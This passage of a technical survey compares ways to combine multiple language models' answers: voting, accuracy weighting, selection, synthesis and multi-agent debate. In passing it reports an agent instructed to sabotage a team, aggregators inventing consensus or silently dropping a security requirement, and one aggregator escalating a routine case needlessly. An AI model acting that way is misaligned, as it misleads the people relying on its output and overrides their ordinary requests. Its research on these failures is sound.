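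## Voting, picking one answer or writing a new one

A builder can leave out the aggregator and count the models' answers. Counting takes almost no computation, and a persuasive wrong argument gets no more weight than any other vote. But a good argument gets no extra weight either, and counting works only if the models all answered the same question, which the three specialists in the shop example did not.

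### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

The case for voting rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers and voters who err independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as voters are added. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven.

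The voters need not be equally good. *The Aggregation Problem*, an essay on combining LLM outputs, gives a version in which only the average accuracy p̄ of the K voters has to exceed one half:

P(majority is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2K(p̄ − ½)²)

This guarantee says little about small groups. For three voters who average 70%, it promises a correct majority only 21% of the time.

Shared mistakes do more damage than a small group does. Suppose that three 70% voters all give one shared answer half the time and vote independently otherwise. The shared answer is right 70% of the time, so the majority is right in

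0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2%

of cases, and half of the gain from voting has gone. Extra voters can't restore it, because they improve only the independent half. Even an unlimited number would reach just 85%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give a general formula for how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question:

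variance = (p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each of N voters, and ρ is the average correlation between any two voters being right. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so three voters give as steady a result as 1.5 independent ones, and adding more voters can't make the result steadier than two independent voters would.

Majority voting is more accurate on questions with more than two options, provided that the wrong votes are spread across different options. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, simulated four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The majority vote was right 85.1% of the time with two options and 95.5% with ten. But real models often choose the same wrong option. When Ai and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions from MMLU on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer, the majority vote was right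 on only 17.2%.

### Giving better voters more weight

With two options, the simulated majority did worse than its best member, which was right 90% of the time, because a plain vote counts a 60% voter as much as a 90% one. Ai and colleagues prove that, for voters who err independently, the best possible weight depends on a voter's accuracy x and the number of options K:

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

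A voter that does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero. With two options, the four simulated voters get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The three weaker voters' weights add up to 2.64, so they overrule the best voter only when all three oppose it. This rule is right 91.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best voter alone.

The advantage disappears if one voter is much better than the rest. Without the 80% voter, the two weakest models have a combined weight of 1.25, which is less than the best model's weight. The weighted vote then always returns the best model's answer, and the builder is paying for two models that have no effect.

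These weights require each voter's accuracy, which normally means testing it on questions with known answers, as Zheng and Zhang did. Ai and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also infer accuracy from how often the voters agree. On two-option questions, independent voters with accuracies x and y agree with probability

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three do better than guessing, the only accuracies that produce these rates are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C, so the accuracies can be calculated without knowing any of the correct answers. With more voters and options, the method searches for the accuracies that best fit all the observed rates.

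Ai and colleagues also propose a rule called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which corrects the vote count directly. For each voter, it estimates how likely an option would be if the other voters had given the answers they rejected, and it subtracts these estimates from the option's votes. In their example, two voters are always right and two guess. If both guessers choose the wrong option, a plain vote ties two to two. The reliable voters never contradict each other, so the rule subtracts less from their option, and it wins. In this example the rule is always right, while a plain vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight.

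The table gives results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The UltraFeedback task is to choose the better of two responses, and the ARMMAN task is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Weights from inferred accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
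| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The inferred weights beat the plain vote on all three tasks, but by at most 1.5 points, and on MMLU the best single model still did better. Ai and colleagues correctly reply that nobody can identify the best model without known answers, but a builder who can write a few dozen test questions would have those answers.

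Inferring accuracy from agreement can give badly wrong estimates when specialists are duplicates. Suppose that B and C are one model with two prompts, each right 70% of the time and always in agreement, while A is independent and right 90% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 66% of questions, and they agree with each other on 100%. The accuracies that fit these agreement rates are 66% for A and 100% for B and C, so the method would always choose the duplicates' answer, even though A is more accurate.

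Real models are less extreme. With eight models from four families, the inferred weights still beat a plain vote on MMLU, 88.5% to 87.2%. But a pipeline that runs one model under three prompts comes much closer to the bad case, so its builder should measure accuracy directly.

### Comparing the reasoning where it splits

Weighting the votes can't help when the only correct voter is the one that is usually least reliable. For that case, Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor, which compares the reasoning of the agents in a multi-agent system instead of taking a final vote.

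AgentAuditor first splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and arranges them in a reasoning tree. It compares each new step with the steps already at that point in the tree, using numerical representations of their meaning. The new step joins an existing step if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new branch. Ten agents that make the same argument in different words should therefore end up on one branch.

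Wherever the tree splits, an LLM called the auditor receives the shared steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch. It picks a branch after checking each one's facts, arithmetic and logic, whether it meets the conditions in the question, and whether it contains unstated assumptions or padding. The prompt also gives the number of agents behind each branch, but tells the auditor to judge the quality of the process instead of its popularity. AgentAuditor follows the chosen branch to the next split and repeats this until it reaches an answer. Because a bad choice would discard everything further along the rejected branch, it can also keep several branches open and decide between them at the end.

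In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the party needs three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater, though the problem doesn't include her among the friends. Both solutions read well as a whole, but each mistake is easy to spot beside the correct step.

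The auditor may side with the larger group, so Yang and colleagues trained it not to rely on group size. They took questions with known answers, found splits where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and trained the auditor to favor the right branch over the wrong one. The examples included both correct majorities and correct minorities, and the branches appeared in random order, so the auditor couldn't reliably find the right branch by its popularity or position.

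The table separates questions the majority answered correctly from those only a minority did. GSM8K consists of school word problems and AMC of competition problems. The judge reads every solution in full and picks one, while the solver solves the problem again.

| Questions | Majority vote | AgentAuditor | Judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 97.28% | 89.60% | 76.87% |
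| GSM8K, only a minority right | 0% | 65.35% | 6.70% | 34.65% |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 91.67% | 83.33% | 75.00% |
| AMC, only a minority right | 0% | 81.82% | 72.73% | 3.64% |

Whether AgentAuditor beats a vote depends on how often the minority is correct. On GSM8K it loses 2.72% of the correct majorities and recovers 65.35% of the correct minorities, so it beats a vote if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. To do the same, the judge would need about 1.6 correct minorities for every correct majority, which is very unlikely. The AMC percentages look like fractions of a tiny set (81.82% is 9/11 and 72.73% is 8/11), so the gap between AgentAuditor and the judge there may be a single question.

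Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor scored an average of about 3.2 points higher than voting. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In some of these systems, the agents debated before the final vote, which can change how many correct minorities remain when the vote is taken.

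### How many overrides help, and how many errors nobody could fix

Yang and colleagues also tested AgentAuditor on questions that need facts instead of calculation. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages, accuracy rose from 29.79% with a vote to 34.17% with the trained auditor. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 59.87% with a vote, 63.37% with the trained auditor and 58.53% with the LLM judge.

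On MuSiQue questions where the agents disagreed, the trained auditor overrode the majority 50.3% of the time, and 25.8% of its overrides produced a correct answer (its precision). A method with low precision can still gain accuracy, because most of the answers it replaces are already wrong. The published percentages imply about 730 overrides, of which around 186 were helpful, 80 were harmful, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. On TriviaQA, the auditor overrode less often (25.6%) and with higher precision (38.8%). The judge overrode 45.7% of the time with a precision of 29.8%. Counting helpful and harmful overrides separately shows a builder whether accuracy rose, which precision alone can't do.

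No selector could have corrected most of the vote's mistakes, because none of the three agents had given the right answer. These absent findings made up 83.1% of the mistakes on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA. A perfect selector would have raised the MuSiQue score only from 29.8% to about 41.7%. A builder with similar numbers should improve the specialists, or what they can search, before working on the aggregator.

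Sampling more answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open reasoning models. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases.

Ma and Zhang then looked for new answers outside the original sample. They generated eight more responses and overrode the vote only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Programs that the model wrote and ran did better. When at least five of the eight had to agree, programs produced 2.81 helpful and 0.67 harmful overrides per 100 questions. Requiring six to agree reduced helpful overrides to 2.59 and eliminated harmful ones.

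A more accurate helper model corrected many more errors, 9.04 per 100 questions with the five-vote rule. But whenever the weakest of the three models had a stronger helper, the pair scored lower than a vote over the helper's eight responses alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result from 67 frontier models. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best one unless a strong signal showed which model to use for each question. Gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, not from adding more models.

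### Writing a new answer from several old ones

The best-known form of synthesis is Mixture-of-Agents, which researchers at Together AI introduced in 2024. According to Klu (2026), several models first answer a prompt independently. Another layer of models then receives the prompt and all the answers, and writes improved ones. After one or more such layers, a single aggregator writes the final response.

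The original idea was to mix different models, but *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* reports that sampling the single best model several times and merging its answers often works better. This version did 6.6% better than the mixture on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to open-ended instructions. Apparently, the weaker models' answers hurt the merged result more than their variety helped it.

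Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) make the strongest case for synthesis in *Beyond Consensus*. Their aggregator reads the agents' full reasoning, not just their answers. Its helpful changes consistently outnumbered its harmful ones, even when it overrode a unanimous answer. They attribute the gain to correct intermediate steps in solutions that a vote would have discarded. For example, one agent may set up an equation correctly but make an arithmetic error, while another sets it up wrongly but does the arithmetic correctly.

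Fadnavis and colleagues' system, Self-Consistent Mixture of Agents, gets varied reasoning from one model by rewording the question without changing its meaning. Rewording did not make the agents' errors any less correlated, so it did not raise the maximum accuracy that voting could reach, but it gave the aggregator more material to combine. They report that the system outperformed pools of different models on science, mathematics and programming tasks. It always synthesises an answer, even when the agents agree.

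An aggregator that reads full solutions also gets another chance to solve the problem, which could explain some of the corrections to unanimous answers. A fair test would give the same model the same number of tokens to solve the problem again without the earlier solutions.

Training can make a small model better at synthesis. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes AggLM, which learns to review and combine several solutions. On the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model scored 35%, a vote over its solutions scored 45%, and the trained aggregator scored 50%. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) uses a formula to merge steps from several solutions into a weighted graph, with a smaller gain over voting. Its method scored 67.5% with four solutions per question, compared with 67.4% for a vote, and 69.9% with twelve solutions, compared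 with 68.9% for a vote.

### How good a selector has to be

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue for selection over synthesis and offer a formula for when a mixed team is worth having. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, and O the average quality of the best answer to each question. A selector's quality s runs from 0, for one that picks at random, to 1, for one that always finds the best answer. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

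Q = sO + (1 − s)M

If the best model alone has quality μ, the mixed team beats it only when s exceeds

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

Take three models that are right on 80%, 70% and 60% of two-option questions, and count accuracy as quality. M is 70% and μ is 80%. If the models err independently, at least one is right on 97.6% of questions, so O is 97.6% and

s* = (80 − 70) / (97.6 − 70) = 0.36

A majority vote among the three is right 78.8% of the time, which corresponds to an s of 0.32. This is just below the threshold s*, so the vote does slightly worse than the best model alone. Correlated errors raise the threshold. If the models' mistakes overlap so much that at least one model is right on only 84% of questions, s* rises to 10/14, or 0.71, and the team needs a far better selector to beat the best model.

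Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks, including code design, fiction, policy and summaries. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Then either a panel of three other models picked the best answer, the three models that wrote the answers voted for the best, or Claude Sonnet merged all three. The panel compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. Because the panel was judging its own picks in the first condition, they repeated the comparison with two independent judges.

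| Team and rule | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, panel selects | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three different models, majority vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three different models, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three answers from Claude Opus, panel selects | 0.512 | 0.500 |

The independent judges still rated selection above synthesis, but selection's lead over a single answer shrank from 31 points to 11. A third independent judge rated almost every comparison a tie, and with that judge included, selection scored exactly 0.5. The result therefore supports selection over synthesis on these tasks much more firmly than it supports running three models at all.

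The synthesis condition was also handicapped because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Claude Opus, had to rewrite the work of three stronger models. Its text was then compared with Claude Opus's own output. Zhao and colleagues' untrained 7-billion-parameter model lowered GPT-4's accuracy in a similar role. A test in which Claude Opus did the merging would show how much of the loss comes from synthesis and how much from using Claude Sonnet.

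### Whether the two results conflict

Maryanskyy and colleagues tell builders to select one answer instead of synthesising a new one, but Fadnavis and colleagues' system always synthesises. This conflict is harder to reconcile than the difference in their measurements, which come from different kinds of task. Fadnavis and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, where a correct step from one solution can fix an error in another. Maryanskyy and colleagues relied on LLM judges' preferences for tasks like writing a short story or a policy memo, and merging three good stories can easily produce a worse one.

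The formula describes only selection, placing the result between the average answer and the best one, so it doesn't settle the matter. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that synthesis has an s of about 0, which rules out any merged answer that is better than all its sources. If every agent gives the same wrong answer, O equals M, the threshold requires division by zero, and selection cannot help. Fadnavis and colleagues report gains in that situation. Xia and colleagues' medical aggregator also correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that all its specialists had got wrong, although some of those answers may have been guesses.

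Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that repeated answers from one model are practically identical. This fits their open-ended tasks, where independent judges called every comparison between Claude Opus's answers and the baseline a tie, but it fails on mathematics problems. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, voting over 16 answers from one model gave the right result on 78.4% of questions, but at least one of the 16 was right on 87.7%.

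The threshold helps explain why *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* found that one strong model beat a mixture. If merging makes poor use of the best answer, the lower average quality of weaker models' answers outweighs the benefit of variety. No published comparison covered here has one capable aggregator both select from and synthesise the same set of answers, on both checkable and open-ended tasks. Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense for builders to try both methods on their own task.

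### When specialists answer different sub-questions

In the shop example, voting and picking one answer both fail because no specialist answered the user's question. A builder could ask all three that question and take a vote, but two of them would be guessing from indirect evidence and could outvote the one that had read the sign. Voting works better if the specialists differ in outlook but can each judge the whole case. In *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialists each recommend an action in an institutional setting, such as cooperating with a request or escalating it. A majority vote generally led to less unnecessary escalation than an LLM aggregator did. In one routine case, the aggregator escalated because of one specialist's concern, although the other two recommended cooperation. Voting gave no answer when all three recommendations differed, and the scores exclude those cases, which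 makes voting look better than it is.

Voting can also work within one sub-question. With a text specialist and an aggregator that each succeed 90% of the time, the shop system was right in 81% of cases. Taking the majority of three independent readings raises the reading accuracy to 97.2% and the system's accuracy to 87.5%. If the three readings share one answer half the time because the same model produced them, the system's accuracy is only 84.2%. Using a higher-resolution crop or a different OCR program therefore helps more than running the same prompt again.

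Lists of findings need a different rule. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of models look for faulty steps in written reasoning. Keeping only the faults that a majority reported cut recall, the share of real faults found, to between 38% and 63%, because the models seldom picked out exactly the same step. A majority rule would likewise discard a finding that only one specialist caught. Keeping every reported fault preserved most of the benefit of having several models. Discussion among the models did better than keeping every fault in four of six panels and worse in two.

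If the builder knows in advance how the findings relate, they can write a fixed rule, such as that a current closure notice on the shop's own door outweighs evidence from lights and passers-by. Anyone can check such a rule, but it won't cover a notice that applies only to the upstairs café. Synthesis can handle unexpected cases, but it may lose findings that only one specialist reported.

*AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives two examples of this loss with GPT-4.1 mini. In one, a specialist's report required the system to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal details. The aggregator's plan for the data pipeline left out both requirements, which appeared in only one of its three inputs. In the other, the aggregator dropped a rule about approved software sources even though a specialist had labelled it "Critical Security Constraint".

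Synthesis can also produce false agreement. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes models that turned irreconcilable positions into a consensus nobody had stated. It proposes checking the draft's claims against the record of the discussion before the reader sees them, and sending back any draft that scores below 0.95 for fidelity. If the positions can't be reconciled, the system reports the disagreement. A separate record of rejected findings, which GAM-Agent's prompt also lacked, can catch omissions too if the aggregator has to account for every specialist finding. A system can also split the reports into claims and vote only on those that several specialists address.

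The table matches each kind of output to the rule to try first. In every case, the best single model belongs in the comparison.

| What the modules return | Rule to try first | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from the same list of options | Majority vote, with accuracy weights if test questions exist | How often the modules make the same mistake |
| Worked solutions to the same problem | Majority vote, then a comparison where the solutions split or a synthesis of the full reasoning | How often any solution has the right answer, and helpful against harmful overrides |
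| Long free-text answers to the same request | Selection by a model that wrote none of them | Whether independent judges prefer the selected answer |
| Lists of faults or risks | Union, followed by merging of duplicates | False alarms |
| Partial findings with a known relation | Fixed rule | Cases that the rule does not cover |
| Partial findings without a known relation | Synthesis by an aggregator that also sees the source | Findings missing from the answer, and agreement that no specialist stated |

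## Whether debate among specialists protects correct findings

Voting, selection and synthesis all start from the specialists' first reports. In a debate, the specialists read each other's reports and can revise their own before the aggregator merges them. A specialist with good evidence can then correct the others, but the others can also persuade that specialist to abandon a correct finding.

### A debate round and the case for it

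The usual debate procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, every agent sees the question and the previous round's answers and reasoning, then writes an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. With three agents and two rounds of debate, this takes nine model calls, compared with three for a plain vote.

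In the shop example, the object specialist might read the text specialist's report of "closed for stocktaking" and add that people counting stock would need the lights on. The aggregator would then receive two reports supporting the right answer instead of one. Debate can sometimes recover an absent finding too, since Du and colleagues found many cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one.

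In one study of debate, agents tended to disagree about uncertain facts and leave them out of the final answer. This helps when the fact is false, but in a multi-expert pipeline, a correct finding may look uncertain just because only one specialist could have made it.

### Finding the expert and using the expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team does as well as its best-informed member. Four models with no assigned roles first answered alone, then held four rounds of open discussion and answered again. The team's answer was the majority vote over these final answers.

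In two of the tasks, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the total number of places the items are from their positions in the official ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind that ranking. A third task, about a student election, had only four candidates to rank, so its errors are smaller. The table gives the average errors.

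| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues split each team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is the error that disappears when the team learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is the error that remains, compared with the expert working alone. On the Moon task, naming the expert did not help, so the whole shortfall of about 10 places came from failing to use the expert. This happened even though the instructions told the agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking as a baseline and to avoid averaging.

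Discussion did no harm when all four agents had the expert's information, though that test had only three runs for each mix of models. An automatic search for better instructions cut the team's error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert. Under the new instructions, the agents were to copy the expert exactly, which removed the need for discussion.

These teams used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. For benchmark questions, Pappu and colleagues built mixed teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly, so the expert changed between questions. The table gives accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, SimpleQA covers short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers very difficult questions from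 many fields.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
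| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but the table doesn't support that description. The published range of 6.3% to 41.1% is how far teams that did not know the expert fell short of a perfect selector's score, which is in the last column. Teams that did know the expert fell short of that score by 3.7% to 24.2%, and they beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks.

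That comparison overstates the teams' performance, because the researchers used the answer key to name an expert for each question. The tuned instructions for SimpleQA also stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. Someone building a pipeline has no answer key, so the column without a named expert is the realistic one. In that column, the team scored below its best member on every benchmark, by 0.5 to 2 points on four of them and by 10.5 points on MATH-500.

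The benchmark results also weaken the claim that the main difficulty is using a known expert. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half the gap to a perfect selector. Failure to use a known expert is well established for the two survival rankings, but there a team can settle on a position halfway between two views, which a multiple-choice question doesn't allow.

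### When each specialist holds part of the evidence

The student election is the closest of these tasks to a multi-expert pipeline. The agents rank four candidates using shared notes, which all of them can see, and unshared notes, which only some can see. The shared notes alone lead to the wrong ranking. In the distributed version, each agent holds the unshared notes on one candidate, so the team can find the right ranking only by pooling them.

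When the teams were not told which agent held which notes, their average error was 5.03. This was no better than ranking the four candidates at random, which gives an average error of 5, even though the teams' combined notes contained the answer. A list showing which agent had privileged information about which candidate lowered the error to 3.80. A single agent with all the notes had an error of 2.60.

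About half of the shortfall therefore came from a lack of information about which agent had which knowledge. Pappu and colleagues report that the group's error exceeded the single agent's by 66.0% without the list and by 17.3% with it. The second figure has a standard error of 17.7 points, so it is compatible with no shortfall. These percentages seem to be averages over separate runs, since the mean errors imply increases of 93% and 46%.

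A multi-expert pipeline can easily supply the list of who holds what by labelling each report with what its specialist examined. The single agent's result matters more for the design, because an agent that holds all the notes is in the same position as an aggregator that reads complete specialist reports. On this task, giving all the notes to one agent worked better than having the holders of the notes discuss them, even when they knew who held what.

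### Compromise and its side benefit

Pappu and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' behavior in 30 conversations per task, each with a named expert. In one conversation from the Moon task, an agent wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused because the team would be on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled temperature. A third agent acknowledged these points and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

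Teams did worse when they compromised more or when the expert gave way, and better when members deferred to the expert. The correlation between the number of compromises and the team's shortfall was 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the election task. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. Compromise may not have caused the shortfall, since conversations that began with more disagreement would also produce more offers of compromise.

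Larger teams fell further behind their expert. In teams of two, four or eight agents, team size correlated with the shortfall at 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks. Every added agent was a non-expert, so the expert's share of the conversation and of the final vote shrank from a half to an eighth. The result therefore may not apply to a team that grows by adding specialists with new evidence.

The same habit limits the damage from a saboteur. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to spoil the team's result, the team's ranking hardly got worse. No agent in this test had expert information, and each condition had only three runs. Still, the two findings together suggest that an outlying view loses influence whether it is right or wrong. A multi-expert pipeline often depends on a finding that only one specialist could make, so the habit that protects it from a bad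 specialist can also make it lose a correct finding.

### Answers that move from right to wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined how individual answers change during debate. Groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations, debated for two rounds. Each combination answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, five times over. The study compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a majority vote on their answers after the debate.

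| Group | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across ten groups and three benchmarks, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine, though many of the changes are small enough to be chance. Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this was also true of the second round alone. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, which is the normal situation for a specialist that alone has the relevant information.

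Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers and should maximise it. These instructions did not reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested debate among small models that judged whether answers were correct. When three copies of Qwen3-4B agreed at the start, the debate stopped. When they disagreed, wrong reasoning from the other copies swayed the correct one in 35% to 40% of cases. The debate scored 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% of one model alone. Mixing in weaker models from other versions of the Qwen family lowered the score to 84.52%.

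The other agents' arguments don't cause all of these changes. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o changed 2,436 answers after seeing its peers' answers. In 55.1% of these cases, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Only 39.4% met a strict test for conformity, which required the model to keep its answer when alone and switch to a peer's answer after seeing it. Reconsideration can also help, as it did in GAM-Agent's tests. A fair test of debate therefore needs a control group of agents that reconsider without seeing each other's answers.

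Peers mainly affect which way a model changes its verdict. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models judge the same material, first blind and then after reading each other's verdicts. One round of sharing verdicts raised the share that were unanimous from 39.5% to 95.2%. Of the 270 changes made by judges who had seen a clear majority, 260 went toward it.

A verifier changed eight of the panel's verdicts when consulted before the debate, all for the better, but changed none after one round because so little disagreement was left. Builders who plan to send disputed cases to a stronger model should do so before the specialists debate.

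### Why similar models echo each other

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already given a mathematical account of this. They treat a model as inferring a hidden concept θ, roughly its reading of the situation, and then answering from that reading. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the messages from the last round, the weight that a model gives to a reading is

weight(θ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

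The first two factors describe what the model would infer alone. Each message then multiplies a reading's weight by the probability that someone with that reading would have written that message.

Suppose a specialist is judging whether a shop is open, and its own evidence favours "closed" by 9 to 1. Each "open" message it receives is twice as likely if the shop is open than if it is closed. After three such messages, the odds are 9 to 8 and the specialist still answers "closed". After a fourth, they are 9 to 16 and it switches to "open". This calculation treats each message as independent evidence, which is reasonable if four observers looked separately but not if the messages come from four copies of one model.

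From this formula, Estornell and Liu prove that a debate among identical models becomes static as their number grows, because the probability that a round changes the most likely reading falls to zero. If enough messages share a reading, they outweigh the other messages and even the question. Each additional agent that shares a misconception also lowers the debate's expected accuracy. The first two results are limits for very large groups, and all three assume that messages affect an answer only through the inferred reading. They therefore explain the pattern in small debates but don't predict its size.

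They propose editing the messages between rounds. One version passes on only the messages that differ most from each other, another keeps those most relevant to the question, and a third looks for misconceptions and tries to refute them. They report better results on four benchmarks with models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Passing on the most varied messages should suit a pipeline in which one specialist holds the decisive finding, because it drops repeated messages first, but it would preserve an isolated mistake just as well.

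Using different models helps less than the theory might suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. So stronger specialists make fewer mistakes but may be more likely to share the ones they do make.

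### Voting compared with debate

Most debates end in a vote, so a gain over a single model may come from the vote rather than the debate. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues on GSM8K, a single Llama model scored 76.4%. A vote over the first answers of three Llama models scored 87.6%, but the three scored only 84.2% after debating, so debating lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Choi, Zhu and Li reported the same pattern more generally in 2025. According to Pappu and colleagues' summary of that work, majority voting drives nearly all of the gains when agents debate and then vote.

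The effect of debate also depends on the type of task. Averaged over the ten groups, debate lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on both common-sense and knowledge questions, and raised it by 0.3 points on school mathematics. A plausible reason is that an agent can check the arithmetic in another agent's solution, but a confident factual claim has no steps to check. Similarly, research on human groups finds that they perform as well as their best member when that member can demonstrate the solution to the others.

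Most of the gain from debate usually comes from voting, but the mixed teams in the expert study are an exception. Pappu and colleagues also ran Du's debate procedure on these teams without naming an expert, and it beat a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks, by 4 to 12 points. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%. Voting scored 14% because the weaker models outnumbered GPT-5, while debate scored 26%. The debate evidently persuaded some of the weaker models to adopt GPT-5's correct answers.

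GPT-5 alone did better than the debate, at a fraction of the cost. Across the five benchmarks, debate beat the best member only on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, by 0.5 and 2 points, differences well within chance for 100 questions. Debate can correct a vote that gives weak models too much influence, but choosing the strongest model or weighting the votes does so at lower cost.

### Eight reviewers of the same paper

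Most of these experiments used questions with a single right answer. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a task that requires judgment and has several kinds of finding to preserve. Panels of up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. They followed the stages of human peer review: separate reviews, the authors' reply, a discussion and a decision by an area chair, who acts as the aggregator.

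A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as another human's did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors, so most of the extra models added little. Even the models' pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Discussion among the same models is unlikely to reveal them.

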